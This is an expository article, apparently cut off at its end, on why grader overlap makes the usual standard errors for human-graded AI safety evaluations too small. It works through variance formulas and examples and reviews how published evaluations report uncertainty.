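# Standard errors for human-graded safety evaluations when graders overlap

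## How people grade safety evaluations, and what an error bar claims

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves when a request is dangerous, illegal or otherwise risky. The testers send a language model a set of prompts, collect its responses, and decide which responses are unsafe. The result is usually a single percentage. In many evaluations, several people grade each response, and each person grades many responses. An unusually strict grader tends to give worse scores to all the responses they grade, so those scores are correlated. The usual formula for the uncertainty of an average assumes that scores vary independently, so it can give an error margin that is too small.

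Researchers in other fields already deal with this difficulty. Their observations can belong to more than one group at a time, as when a pupil has several teachers, a hospital patient has several doctors, or a coalition government has several parties. Their corrections might also work for safety evaluations if the two kinds of data are similar enough.

### From a prompt to a headline rate

Graders judge the response. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, separate the risk of a question from the safety of the answer, because a model can refuse a plainly harmful question yet give harmful detail in response to an indirect one. They put 9,415 Chinese-language queries to four models and labelled each response safe, unsafe or disputed. Across the models, 0.93% to 3.35% of responses to plain queries were labelled unsafe, compared with 11.68% to 30.05% of responses to queries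 disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

Other evaluations report much the same quantity under other names. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines an "unsafe rate" as the share of responses that break at least one item on a checklist written for that prompt without qualifying for an exemption. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), from a network of government AI safety institutes, instead reports the share of responses that human graders found acceptable, which was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for another. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of tasks that human graders marked "Pass".

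Suppose a small evaluation has six prompts, with one response to each, and four graders, A to D. Each response gets two ratings, from two different graders, and a rating is 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. A response's score is the average of its ratings.

| Response | Graders | Ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A, C | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A, D | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | B, C | 0, 0 | 0 |
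| 5 | B, D | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 6 | C, D | 0, 0 | 0 |

The six scores average 0.33, so the headline result is "33% unsafe". Grader A rated all three responses they graded unsafe, while the other graders gave one unsafe rating out of nine. Perhaps A happened to receive the three worst responses. Or perhaps A has a large grader effect, meaning that A is stricter across all responses than the average member of the grader pool (all the people who might have graded). If a very lenient grader had taken A's place and passed all three, the headline result would have been 8% for the same model.

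Real studies have to make more decisions at each step. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes DICES, a set of chatbot conversations built to study disagreement about safety. Each grader answers 16 or 24 detailed questions about each conversation. The grader's overall rating is "unsafe" if they answer "Yes" to any question, and "unsure" if they answer "Unsure" to at least one and "Yes" to none.

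Undecided ratings can change the reported violation rate considerably, depending on whether they are counted. In a pilot evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked graders whether an application had broken its content rules, and NIST (2025) counted 185 yes, 445 no and 334 with no clear answer. The violation rate was 29% of the clear answers, or 19% of all ratings.

The rule for combining ratings also affects the result. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, had ten people grade each sampled response to check labels a language model had produced. Individual ratings matched those labels 72.6% of the time. The majority verdict matched on 82.7% of responses, even with every 5–5 split counted as a miss. This result is an agreement rate rather than an unsafe rate, but it is also an average over responses, and a strict grader can shift it in the same way.

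### Standard error, confidence interval, coverage

If the evaluators had picked different prompts, they would have got a slightly different percentage. The standard error estimates the standard deviation of the result over repetitions of the study. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the version now common for language models. He treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number, n. If every score is 0 or 1 and a share p of them are 1, this reduces to √(p(1 − p)/n).

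Take 400 responses, each scored 0 or 1, of which 80 are unsafe. The rate is 20% and the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/400) = 0.02, or two percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 16.1% to 23.9%. (Scores that average several ratings can be fractions, as in the miniature evaluation, and then the shortcut with p no longer applies. Miller points out that it tends to give too large a figure for fractional scores. The six scores above have a standard error of 17 percentage points by the general formula and 19 by the shortcut.)

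The "95%" describes the procedure. If the evaluators ran the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually do is called the coverage. A 95% interval with only 80% coverage misses the true rate 20% of the time instead of 5%, and a reader can't detect this from one published interval.

Researchers can measure coverage when they know the true value, which in practice means simulating data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew true success rates at random, generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of several sizes, and counted how often the standard interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The simulated scores were independent, so the shortfall came purely from using a large-sample approximation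 on a small sample. Shared graders can also reduce coverage, because the formula divides by the square root of n as though the scores were independent.

### Three ways to hand out the work

Which scores can be correlated depends on who grades which responses. Each of the three designs below distributes twelve ratings across the same six responses.

| Response | Separate teams | Fully crossed | Overlapping graders |
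|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | A, B | A, B | A, C |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | A, D |
| 4 | C, D | A, B | B, C |
| 5 | C, D | A, B | B, D |
| 6 | C, D | A, B | C, D |

With separate teams, the same two graders judge responses 1, 2 and 3, and two other graders judge responses 4, 5 and 6. In the fully crossed design, every grader judges every response, so all responses have the same graders.

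In the overlapping arrangement, the six responses form fifteen pairs. Twelve pairs have exactly one grader in common, and three (1 and 6, 2 and 5, 3 and 4) have none. Responses 1 and 6 are still connected indirectly, because each shares a grader with response 2. An analyst can divide the separate-teams data into two blocks with no grader in common, but can't do this with the overlapping data. Several standard corrections require such a division.

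All three arrangements occur in practice. The multilingual exercise comes close to having separate teams, since each institute graded between one and three languages. A strict institute would therefore make only its own languages look less safe. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that most languages had few graders and little cross-checking. They also attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and non-English verdicts to real differences in content rather than the graders' subjectivity. This is reassuring, but it is the institutes' own interpretation of their disagreements. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, divided 3,000 responses among eighteen bilingual graders and had only a subset graded more than once, so most responses were in effect graded by separate teams with one member each.

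Fully crossed designs quickly become expensive because every extra grader has to judge every response. Even so, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations in one half of DICES. The researchers later discarded the ratings from 19 of them for careless work.

The other half of DICES has overlapping graders. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 173 people in India and the United States to rate 990 conversations. Each conversation got 60 to 70 ratings, and each person saw only part of the set, a little over 400 conversations on average. Most annotation tasks, by their account, use three to five people per conversation.

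The NIST pilot is closer to the usual scale. It covered seven applications from five organisations, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe, and four graders supplied all 964 of its risk ratings, from 508 dialogues. That is an average of about 240 ratings each, so one person's strictness could affect a quarter of the ratings. NIST's *ARIA Annotation* slides list the agency's steps to keep its graders consistent: training, a common annotation scheme, feedback and calibration, and a quality check. Such measures can reduce the differences between graders, but they don't change which ratings share a grader.

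### One dataset, two layouts

An analyst can store the ratings from any of these arrangements in two ways, and statisticians have a separate name for each.

The first layout has one row per response. The miniature evaluation then has six rows, each with a score and a note of who graded it. This is multiple membership data: one observation belongs to several groups at once, and a weight says how much it belongs to each. In Leckie (2019), in *Multiple membership multilevel models*, the standard illustration is a pupil who has two lessons a week with one teacher and three with another, and who therefore belongs to them with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A response whose score is a plain average of two ratings belongs to each grader with weight one half. If u stands for a grader effect, the score of response 1 is

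score₁ = overall average + ½u_A + ½u_B + remainder.

The second layout has one row per rating. The miniature evaluation now has twelve rows, the first of which reads "response 1, grader A, unsafe". Each row belongs to exactly one response and exactly one grader, and neither grouping fits inside the other, since a response has several graders and a grader several responses. The name for this is cross-classified data. Leckie (2019), in *Cross-classified multilevel models*, gives a close parallel from education, where several raters mark the essays of the same students and every mark belongs to one rater and one student. For the first row,

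rating₁A = overall average + effect of response 1 + u_A + remainder.

Averaging converts the second layout into the first and can't be reversed. A score of 0.5 on response 1 shows that the two graders split, but not that A was the one who objected. The twelve-row version keeps each grader's rating of the same response, which is the most direct evidence about strictness. Methods that estimate each grader's effect can use this evidence. If an evaluator publishes only averaged scores, an analyst has to infer grader effects from the pattern of scores across responses, which is possible only if the file records who graded what.

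In the longer layout, the fully crossed half of DICES has 36,400 rows without the 19 discarded graders, and about a third of those rows are rated unsafe. Treating the rows as independent in the simple formula gives a standard error of roughly a quarter of a percentage point. This is misleading because the formula does not account for the rows coming from only 350 conversations and 104 graders. Accounting for just one of these groupings does not fully fix the problem. Leckie warns that an analysis that omits one of two crossed groupings typically overstates the importance of the one it keeps. He also describes a limit that applies to most grading data. When each combination occurs only once, as when a grader rates a response a single time, no model can separate that grader's particular reaction to that response from random error.

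### What would be repeated?

A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if the study were repeated, so evaluators have to decide what a repetition would change. They have already had to make this choice for prompts. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary released in February 2026, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on exactly the questions in the test and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include uncertainty from the choice of questions. The same data can therefore show a significant difference between two models in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

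The same choice applies to graders. Suppose the miniature evaluation were run again with six new prompts and the same four people. If A is strict, the headline would be too high by a similar amount in every run, so A's strictness would hardly show up as variation between runs. Suppose instead that each run drew four new people from the pool. Some runs would include somebody like A and others would not, so the headline would vary, and the standard error would have to include that variation. Miller's formula accounts for drawing new prompts but not for drawing new graders. To judge whether an error bar on a human-graded evaluation is too short, we therefore need to know whether the same graders would return if the study were repeated.

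## Why shared graders make the true error larger

If a repeat of the study would use new graders as well as new prompts, the usual standard error omits almost all of the variation from graders. A short derivation shows how much this matters.

### From one score to the average of all scores

Take an evaluation with N responses, K graders on each response, and J graders altogether, all equally busy. Each score has four parts:

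score of response i = overall average + response effect + weighted sum of grader effects + noise

The response effect is how much better or worse the whole grader pool would judge this response to be than the average response. Leckie uses the same weighted sum for a pupil's teachers. The weights on a response add up to one, so each of K graders has a weight of 1/K. The noise is whatever else affects the ratings, such as slips of attention or a grader's particular reaction to this response. The derivation treats the last three parts as random draws from distributions centred on zero. The variance of each distribution, its standard deviation squared, measures how much the draws differ.

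Averaging the N scores shrinks these parts at different rates. There are N response effects, and the average of N independent draws has a variance N times smaller than that of a single draw. There are N × K pieces of noise, one for each rating. But there are only J grader effects, however many responses the graders read. If they share the work equally, the headline rate contains the plain average of their J effects. So

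variance of the headline rate = response variance/N + noise variance/(NK) + grader variance/J

and the true standard error is the square root of this sum.

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) proves a more general version for data such as customers' ratings of films. The proof treats the pattern of who rated what as fixed. It assumes the effects are uncorrelated with one another, but they need not follow a bell curve. The three-term sum is older than Owen's paper. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (Ellis, 2023) describes its use in generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement that splits the variation in test scores among its sources. In that setting, persons replace responses and test items replace graders. Ellis points out that the formula gives the variance over all the tests that could have been drawn from a pool of items, and that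 it need not hold exactly for any single test. For graders, the formula likewise describes an average over the panels that evaluators might have hired.

### The same result from pairs of scores

The grader term can also be built up from pairs of responses. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. Two scores move together in this model only through the graders they share, so

covariance of two scores = grader variance × sum, over shared graders, of the product of their two weights

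When each response has three graders, two responses that share one grader have a covariance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the grader variance. The covariance is 2/9 if they share two graders and 1/3 if they share all three. *A Multilevel Model for Coalition Governments* (Rosche, 2026) gives the same expression for governments that share parties. The covariance grows with the overlap and is zero when two governments have no party in common.

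The formula holds in the miniature evaluation with six responses and four graders. Twelve of the fifteen pairs of responses share one grader, and the two scores in each of those pairs have a covariance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the grader variance. Each score's own variance includes half the grader variance. The variance of an average of six scores is the sum of the six variances, plus twice the sum of the pair covariances, all divided by 36. The grader part is therefore (6 × 1/2 + 2 × 12 × 1/4)/36 = 1/4 of the grader variance, which matches the formula with J = 4.

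The same arithmetic applies to the other two ways of assigning the twelve ratings. The last column below shows how much of the grader variance the usual formula captures on average.

| Arrangement | Pairs that share graders | Grader variance in the true variance | Grader variance in the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | 6 pairs share two | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Fully crossed, A and B only | 15 pairs share two | 0.50 | 0 |
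| Overlapping graders | 12 pairs share one | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Separate teams and overlapping graders give the same true variance if every response gets the same number of equally weighted ratings, because the variance then depends on each grader's share of the work and not on how the graders overlap. The fully crossed version has a larger variance here because it uses two graders instead of four. Overlap does, however, make the error harder to correct.

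### Why the usual formula leaves it out

The usual formula estimates uncertainty from the spread of the scores around their own mean. If the graders are all three percentage points too strict, every score and the mean rise by three points, and the spread stays the same. An analyst therefore can't detect the shift from the spread alone.

Some of the grader variance shows up in the spread, because different responses have different graders. If one response went to three strict people and another to three lenient ones, their scores will be further apart. On average, the squared spread equals the variance of a single score minus the average covariance between two scores. Shared graders make these covariances positive, which raises the true variance of the mean and slightly reduces the spread the analyst uses to estimate it. In a fully crossed design, the grader variance in a single score equals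 the grader covariance between two scores, so none of it is left in the spread.

Treating every rating as independent understates the error further. Owen measures this effect with ν (the Greek letter nu), which for graders is the average number of ratings that come from the same person as a given rating, including that rating itself. The grader variance counts ν times in the variance of the mean, but the naive calculation counts it slightly less than once. In a set of 100 million Netflix film ratings, ν was about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) extends the result to data with three or more crossed groupings, such as an evaluation where ratings also share a prompt template.

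### A thousand responses and fifteen graders

For example, an evaluation might have 1,000 responses, each rated by three of fifteen graders who share the work equally, so each grader supplies 200 of the 3,000 ratings. If the response variance is 0.09, the noise variance 0.09 and the grader variance 0.01, the total is 0.19, which is about the variance of 0-or-1 ratings when a quarter of them are "unsafe".

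A grader variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1, so a typical grader calls responses unsafe about ten percentage points more or less often than the pool does on average. This accounts for only 5% of the variation in ratings, a modest figure beside the 27–33% that *L2-Bench* (2026) attributes to rater severity in an education benchmark. The true variance of the headline rate is

0.09/1,000 + 0.09/3,000 + 0.01/15 = 0.00009 + 0.00003 + 0.00067 = 0.00079

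and the true standard error is about 0.028. The grader term makes up 85% of the variance, although graders account for 5% of the variation in individual ratings.

The usual formula gives a much smaller standard error. The responses contribute about 0.09 to the squared spread of the scores, the noise contributes 0.03 (0.09 divided by three ratings), and differences between graders contribute 0.003. Dividing the total by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.011. The evaluators would report a rate of, say, 25% with a margin of 2.2 points either way, when the margin should be 5.5 points. If the headline rate roughly follows a bell curve, their 95% interval would contain the true rate only 56% of the time.

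If the evaluators assign graders at random, nearly half of all pairs of responses share no grader, and the average correlation between two scores is only about 0.005. That would be very hard to notice in any one pair, but 1,000 responses form 499,500 pairs, and their covariances add up rather than cancel out.

The problem is milder for governments that share parties, at least as measured by how many governments each party joins. In the data Rosche uses, a party has taken part in a little over seven governments on average since the Second World War, while each of the fifteen graders here judges 200 responses.

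### The floor under the error

Changing the number of responses or graders gives the following results. The coverage column again assumes a bell curve.

| Responses | Graders | Usual standard error | True standard error | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.011 | 0.028 | 56% |
| 2,000 | 15 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.004 | 0.026 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 89% |

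Adding responses hardly reduces the true error, because the grader term doesn't contain N. With fifteen graders, the true standard error can't fall below √(0.01/15), or about 0.026. The usual standard error keeps falling, so doubling the number of prompts gives a narrower confidence interval that is less likely to contain the true value.

Asking the same graders for more ratings barely reduces the true standard error. If the fifteen graders gave six ratings per response instead of three, the work would double and the true standard error would fall from 0.0280 to 0.0278. Spreading the original 3,000 ratings over 150 graders would halve the true standard error.

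Many panels have fewer than fifteen people. Four annotators scored the responses for the human check in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), which compared versions of small language models, and four graders supplied all the risk ratings in the NIST pilot. With four graders who each judge the same number of responses and a grader variance of 0.01, the floor on the standard error is 0.05. A 95% interval would then extend at least about ten points either way, however many responses the graders judged.

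Psychologists have found a similar limit in experiments where a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli, such as photographs or words. Having few stimuli limits these experiments in much the same way that having few graders limits a safety evaluation. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. According to *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, adding participants to a crossed design typically raises power only up to some maximum, which can be low if there are few stimuli.

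Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, finds such a limit in evaluations where language models do the grading. He split the variation in 350,000 judgements among the systems under test, the items (the prompts), the judges and their combinations. One source of error was that judges differed over which systems deserved higher scores. Its contribution shrinks with the number of judges and is unaffected by the number of items. On prompts from the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, a single judge needed 153 items to match the reliability of two judges with 30 items. Anand's judges are models, and his error concerns differences between systems, so these numbers don't transfer to a human-graded unsafe rate. The algebra is the same, though. (A grader's general strictness cancels out when the same people grade two models in equal proportions, but a preference for one of the models does not.)

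### When a few people do most of the work

So far every grader has done the same amount. In general, each grader effect enters the headline rate in proportion to that person's share of the ratings, and the grader term becomes

grader variance × sum of the squared workload shares

The effective number of graders is one divided by the sum of the squares of each grader's share of the work. It equals the actual number of graders when they all do equal work and is smaller otherwise. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament. A parliament with two large parties and several tiny ones has an effective number not far above two.

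Suppose three of the fifteen graders do half of the work, so that each has a share of 1/6 and each of the other twelve has a share of 1/24. The squared shares add up to 3/36 + 12/576 = 0.104, so the effective number of graders is 1/0.104 = 9.6. The true standard error rises from 0.028 to about 0.034. The usual standard error stays at 0.011, because unequal workloads barely change the spread of the scores.

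Or suppose that, to keep standards consistent, one experienced grader rates every response and the other fourteen equally share the remaining two ratings per response. The experienced grader then gives a third of all the ratings, so the effective number of graders falls to 7 and the true standard error is about 0.039.

These figures assume that busy and occasional graders come from the same distribution. Owen's general formula lets each grader have their own variance and weights it by the square of their workload. If the busiest graders also have the most unusual standards, an estimate of grader variance that counts everyone equally will be too low for calculating the standard error.

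### Small effects, large workloads

Survey researchers have a rule of thumb for the same problem with interviewers. Suppose each respondent has one interviewer, each interviewer does m interviews, and a fraction ρ of the variation in answers comes from differences between interviewers. The variance of the average answer is then 1 + ρ(m − 1) times what it would be with independent answers, as *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting* explains. In face-to-face surveys, ρ ranges from 1% to 12% and is mostly below 2%. With 200 interviews per interviewer, even a ρ of 2% multiplies the variance by about five and more than doubles the standard error.

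*Accounting for clustering for self-reported outcomes* (Mwanga, Kipchirchir and colleagues, 2025) reports how correcting for clustering changed an estimate of epilepsy prevalence in two informal settlements in Nairobi. Trained interviewers screened the residents, and neurologists then examined the possible cases. The uncorrected prevalence was 9.40 cases per 1,000 people, with a 95% interval from 8.60 to 10.20. After the researchers allowed for people sharing a household, an interviewer and a site, the estimate was 9.15 and the interval ran from 7.11 to 11.20, about two and a half times as wide. The published interval adjusts for all three groupings at once, and interviewers explain only part of the widening. The correlation was 0.397 within households, compared with 0.101 among people who had the same interviewer.

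### When the error is negligible

A single ratio shows whether an evaluator needs to worry:

(N / effective number of graders) × grader variance / (response variance + noise variance/K)

This ratio is the grader term divided by the sum of the other two terms. In the main example it is 67 × 0.01/0.12, or about 5.6, so the true variance is 6.6 times what it would be if all graders were equally strict. If the ratio is far below one, the usual standard error is close enough.

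A large group of graders who share the work evenly can keep the true standard error close to the usual one, but this may take hundreds of people. In the example, keeping it within 10% of the usual one would take about 340 graders with around nine ratings each. The half of DICES with overlapping graders had 173 graders and 990 conversations. If it had the example's variances and its graders had done equal work, its true standard error would still be more than 25% larger than the usual one.

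The other way to stay within the same 10% is for graders to differ very little. With fifteen graders, the standard deviation of their effects would have to be about two percentage points instead of ten. Some expert panels may be that consistent. Li and colleagues used three annotators with experience in safety evaluation or similar work, who agreed unanimously on 97.88% of cases before settling their disagreements. If all three label every response, their unsafe rates can't differ by more than 2.12 points. The grader variance estimated from these three would then add at most about 0.7 points of standard error, despite the small panel.

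Three graders are too few to estimate a variance reliably, and high agreement among them shows only that they grade alike. They may all have learned the same strict reading of the rules in training, in which case a differently trained team could produce a different headline rate.

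## The view that it is enough to average the graders and cluster on prompts

A common way to put an error bar on a human-graded evaluation leaves out grader effects. The evaluators average the ratings of each response into one score, group responses whose prompts are related, and compute a clustered standard error, which allows scores in the same group to be correlated. The method doesn't require a model of how people grade or a record of who graded what, so an outsider can apply it to a published file of scores. It also avoids treating related prompts as unrelated and counting every rating as separate evidence, two mistakes that can each make a confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be.

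### Clustering on prompts

The current advice goes back to Miller. His basic formula treats every prompt as a separate random draw, but many evaluations draw their prompts in batches, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several of those questions wrong, so ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten questions about ten passages. Miller's formula adds a term for this:

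clustered variance = usual variance + (1/n²) × sum of (score i − mean) × (score j − mean)

Here n is the number of scores, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different responses i and j in the same group. The clustered standard error is the square root of the result. Each product is positive when both scores lie on the same side of the mean. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the clustered standard error is close to the usual one. If the scores within each group are identical, each group counts as a single observation. An evaluation with 400 responses and a 20% unsafe rate has a usual standard error of two percentage points. If the responses came in 100 groups of four and each group was all safe or all unsafe, the clustered standard error would be four points.

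Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What forms a group | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Translations of one maths question | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The adjustment matters a lot for DROP and hardly at all for RACE-H, although both test reading comprehension. MGSM has ten versions of each question, so its ratio corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between two versions of the same question.

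*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measures how coverage changes when evaluators ignore such groups. The benchmark GSM-Symbolic has many variants of each maths problem, made from one template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, in some runs from 100 templates and in others from ten. The standard deviation of the score was 9.2 percentage points with ten templates, compared with 2.7 with 100. The usual 95% interval was about as wide with ten templates as with 100, but its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose as clustering on them, raised coverage to 85%.

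That is a large improvement but still short of 95%, because ten templates give a poor estimate of how much templates differ. Qiu found a more extreme case in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from twelve software repositories. Resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage when 40 tasks came from two repositories, and zero when they all came from one, because there were no other repositories to draw. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered interval from Miller's formula also fell short of its stated coverage in simulations of small evaluations with grouped questions. On the concentrated GSM-Symbolic draws, Qiu restored coverage to between 93% and 98% by widening the usual interval, using a correlation estimated from a separate set of questions.

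Safety evaluations also often include related prompts, such as one dangerous request in several disguises or languages. An evaluator who ignores this can report far too narrow an interval, even if the graders are perfectly consistent. This is a strong reason to cluster on groups of related prompts, provided there are many groups.

### Averaging the ratings

Miller also advises testers who have a model answer each question several times to reduce random variation. He says they should average the scores for each question and compute the standard error from those averages, rather than pool all the answers as though they were independent draws. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language version of the paper, gives the same advice and notes that the evaluation framework Inspect does the averaging automatically. A reader could easily extend this advice to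 several people's ratings of one response.

Averaging corrects for the correlation between ratings of the same response. In the example with 1,000 responses and fifteen graders, there are 3,000 ratings, each with a variance of 0.19. An analyst who treats them as independent gets a standard error of √(0.19/3,000), or 0.008. Averaging the three ratings of each response first gives 0.011. The first figure is too low because three people who read the same dangerous answer will tend to call it unsafe, so the second and third ratings partly repeat the first. The gap grows with the number of ratings per response. With ten, pooling would give 0.004 and averaging would give 0.010.

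Averaging the ratings of each response is a form of clustering when every response has the same number of ratings. Suppose the analyst keeps all 3,000 rows and applies Miller's formula with each response as a group. The deviations of a response's three ratings from the overall mean add up to three times the deviation of their average. Dividing by the number of rows instead of the number of responses cancels the three, so the standard error is the same except for a negligible difference between dividing by 1,000 and by 999.

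Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much repeated ratings are worth. Their raters were seven language models and not people. Each model judged 250 answers to reasoning questions ten times under each of three prompts, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item, then K ratings are worth

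K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. At the median correlation across all settings, a standard error that treated the ten as independent was about 2.7 times too small. More repetition would hardly help, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. For the most strongly correlated model under the benchmark's standard prompt, going from ten ratings to twenty raises the value from 1.116 to 1.123.

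People's ratings are probably less alike than that, because asking one model ten times is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. Zhang and Martinez also compared items with the same correct verdict, so their correlation leaves out the real difference between right and wrong answers. In the fifteen-grader example, ratings agree mainly because of that kind of difference between responses. The correlation there is 0.09/0.19, or 0.47, so three ratings are worth about one and a half independent ones.

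Averaging also reduces the remaining noise. With one rating per response, the usual standard error in the example would be 0.014 instead of 0.011. Both steps of the common approach are therefore correct, even if they are not enough.

### What recent evaluations report

Some prominent human-graded results have no error bars. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update meant to improve how its chatbot responds to people in distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from new and older models. Compared with GPT-4o, the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses in conversations about severe mental health symptoms (n = 677), 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide (n = 630), and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance on AI (n = 507).

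The text of the announcement gives no interval for these reductions. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, but some of them wrote model answers or gave general advice, and OpenAI does not say how many rated responses or how many ratings each response received. Some responses must have had at least two, because OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A reader can't tell whether five people did most of the rating or a hundred shared it, and the true standard error depends heavily on how the work was divided.

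Language models graded the responses in the formal safety tests for the same update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of responses without disallowed content rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on a new mental health test, but it gives no intervals for its rates either. A change that large would still be clear after almost any correction, but several others in the document are under two percentage points.

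In some health evaluations, people's judgements enter earlier. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* explains that their feedback becomes rubrics, the written criteria for judging other responses. A strict physician can therefore affect the scores of responses they have never read. HealthBench Professional is a benchmark built from clinicians' conversations with chatbots. At least three physicians adjudicated each example over three review phases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). If the later reviewers see the earlier verdicts, the result is closer to one carefully checked judgement than to three independent ones. The trade publication Becker's Physician Leadership, in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, lists scores of 59.0 for OpenAI's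 clinical product and 43.7 for physicians, without intervals.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, do use clustering, though for a different quantity. They tested AI agents that operate phones, using 700 risky moments such as a screen asking for payment. Software classified each action by comparing it with reference actions. The main rates have no error bars, because the researchers regard them as exact measurements on a fixed set of cases. To check the classification scheme, two experts independently labelled a sample of the agents' outputs, and 198 outputs got a label from both. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of between 0.689 and 0.853 with 95% confidence. (Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.)

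The researchers computed that interval by resampling whole cases, so it accounts for several outputs coming from the same risky moment. Both experts labelled all 198 outputs, so every resample has the same pair of graders. The interval therefore shows how much this pair's agreement might vary with other cases, but not how well another pair would have agreed.

*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) comes closer to the full two-step approach. It compares stories written from complete instructions with stories written from instructions that arrive in pieces. In its human study, the researchers averaged three ratings per response and then took the difference within each of 50 matched pairs. They resampled those pairs to get an interval for the correlation between human and automated scores. They also repeated the comparison with "reviewer-centered"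 scores, which are measured from each reviewer's own average. This sensibly checks whether a harsh reviewer happened to see more of one kind of story, but it can't provide an error bar for an unsafe rate, because centring gives every grader the same average.

*MuSeToM* (2026) is unusually clear about what its intervals cover. The benchmark tests how readers of a story revise their beliefs when they get new sensory cues, and compares language models with three human evaluations. The researchers computed the intervals by resampling stories and state that the results "do not estimate variability across a broader human population". The people in that study took the test rather than grading it, but the same limit applies to any interval for human grades that resamples only prompts.

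Even in large collections, a few graders can do much of the scoring. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) combines seven earlier studies into a benchmark with 9,217 physician scores for 5,250 response-rubric pairs. Eleven physicians supplied all the scores, an average of about 840 each.

### What the formula leaves out

Miller's paper does not discuss human graders. It splits each score into the average that the model would get on that question and a random component. Graders' slips of attention fit into the random component because they are independent from one response to the next. But the strictness of someone who grades 200 responses affects all 200 scores, so its effects are not independent.

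The clustered formula adds products only for pairs of responses in the same prompt group. It treats responses in different groups as independent, even if the same three people graded both. In the miniature evaluation with six unrelated prompts, each group contains one response, so the formula adds no products, although most pairs of responses share a grader.

Suppose the 1,000 responses in the larger example come from 250 groups of four related prompts, and the evaluators assign graders at random. About 258,000 pairs of responses then share at least one grader, but clustering on prompts accounts for only the 1,500 pairs within a prompt group.

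Clustering on prompts still misses nearly all of the grader variance when graders are assigned by prompt group. If the same three people grade all four responses in a group, the formula captures some of the effect of their strictness. But each of the fifteen graders would still work on about 50 groups, so the formula would capture under 2% of the grader term in the true variance. It would capture the whole term only if no grader worked on more than one group, which would take at least 750 graders here.

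The general principle behind Miller's advice also applies to graders. Anthropic recommends clustering "on the unit of randomization", meaning whatever the evaluators drew at random, such as passages of text. Evaluators who also draw their graders from a larger pool have a second unit of randomization, which clustering on prompts doesn't account for. Clustering on prompts is therefore still justified, but it isn't enough by itself.

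### Whether training and rubrics are enough

Defenders of the common approach can accept all this and reply that the missing term is small in practice. Evaluators train their graders and give them detailed rubrics so that the result won't depend on who does the grading.

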